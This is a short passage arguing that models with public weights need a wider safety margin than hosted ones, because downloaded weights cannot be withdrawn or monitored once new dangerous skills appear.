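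Models with public weights need the widest margin. A company that hosts its own model can add protections or withdraw the model when a new skill turns out to be dangerous, so its margin has to last only until somebody notices the danger. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take them back or see which skills people use with the model, so the margin has to cover every skill anybody writes while the model is still in use.
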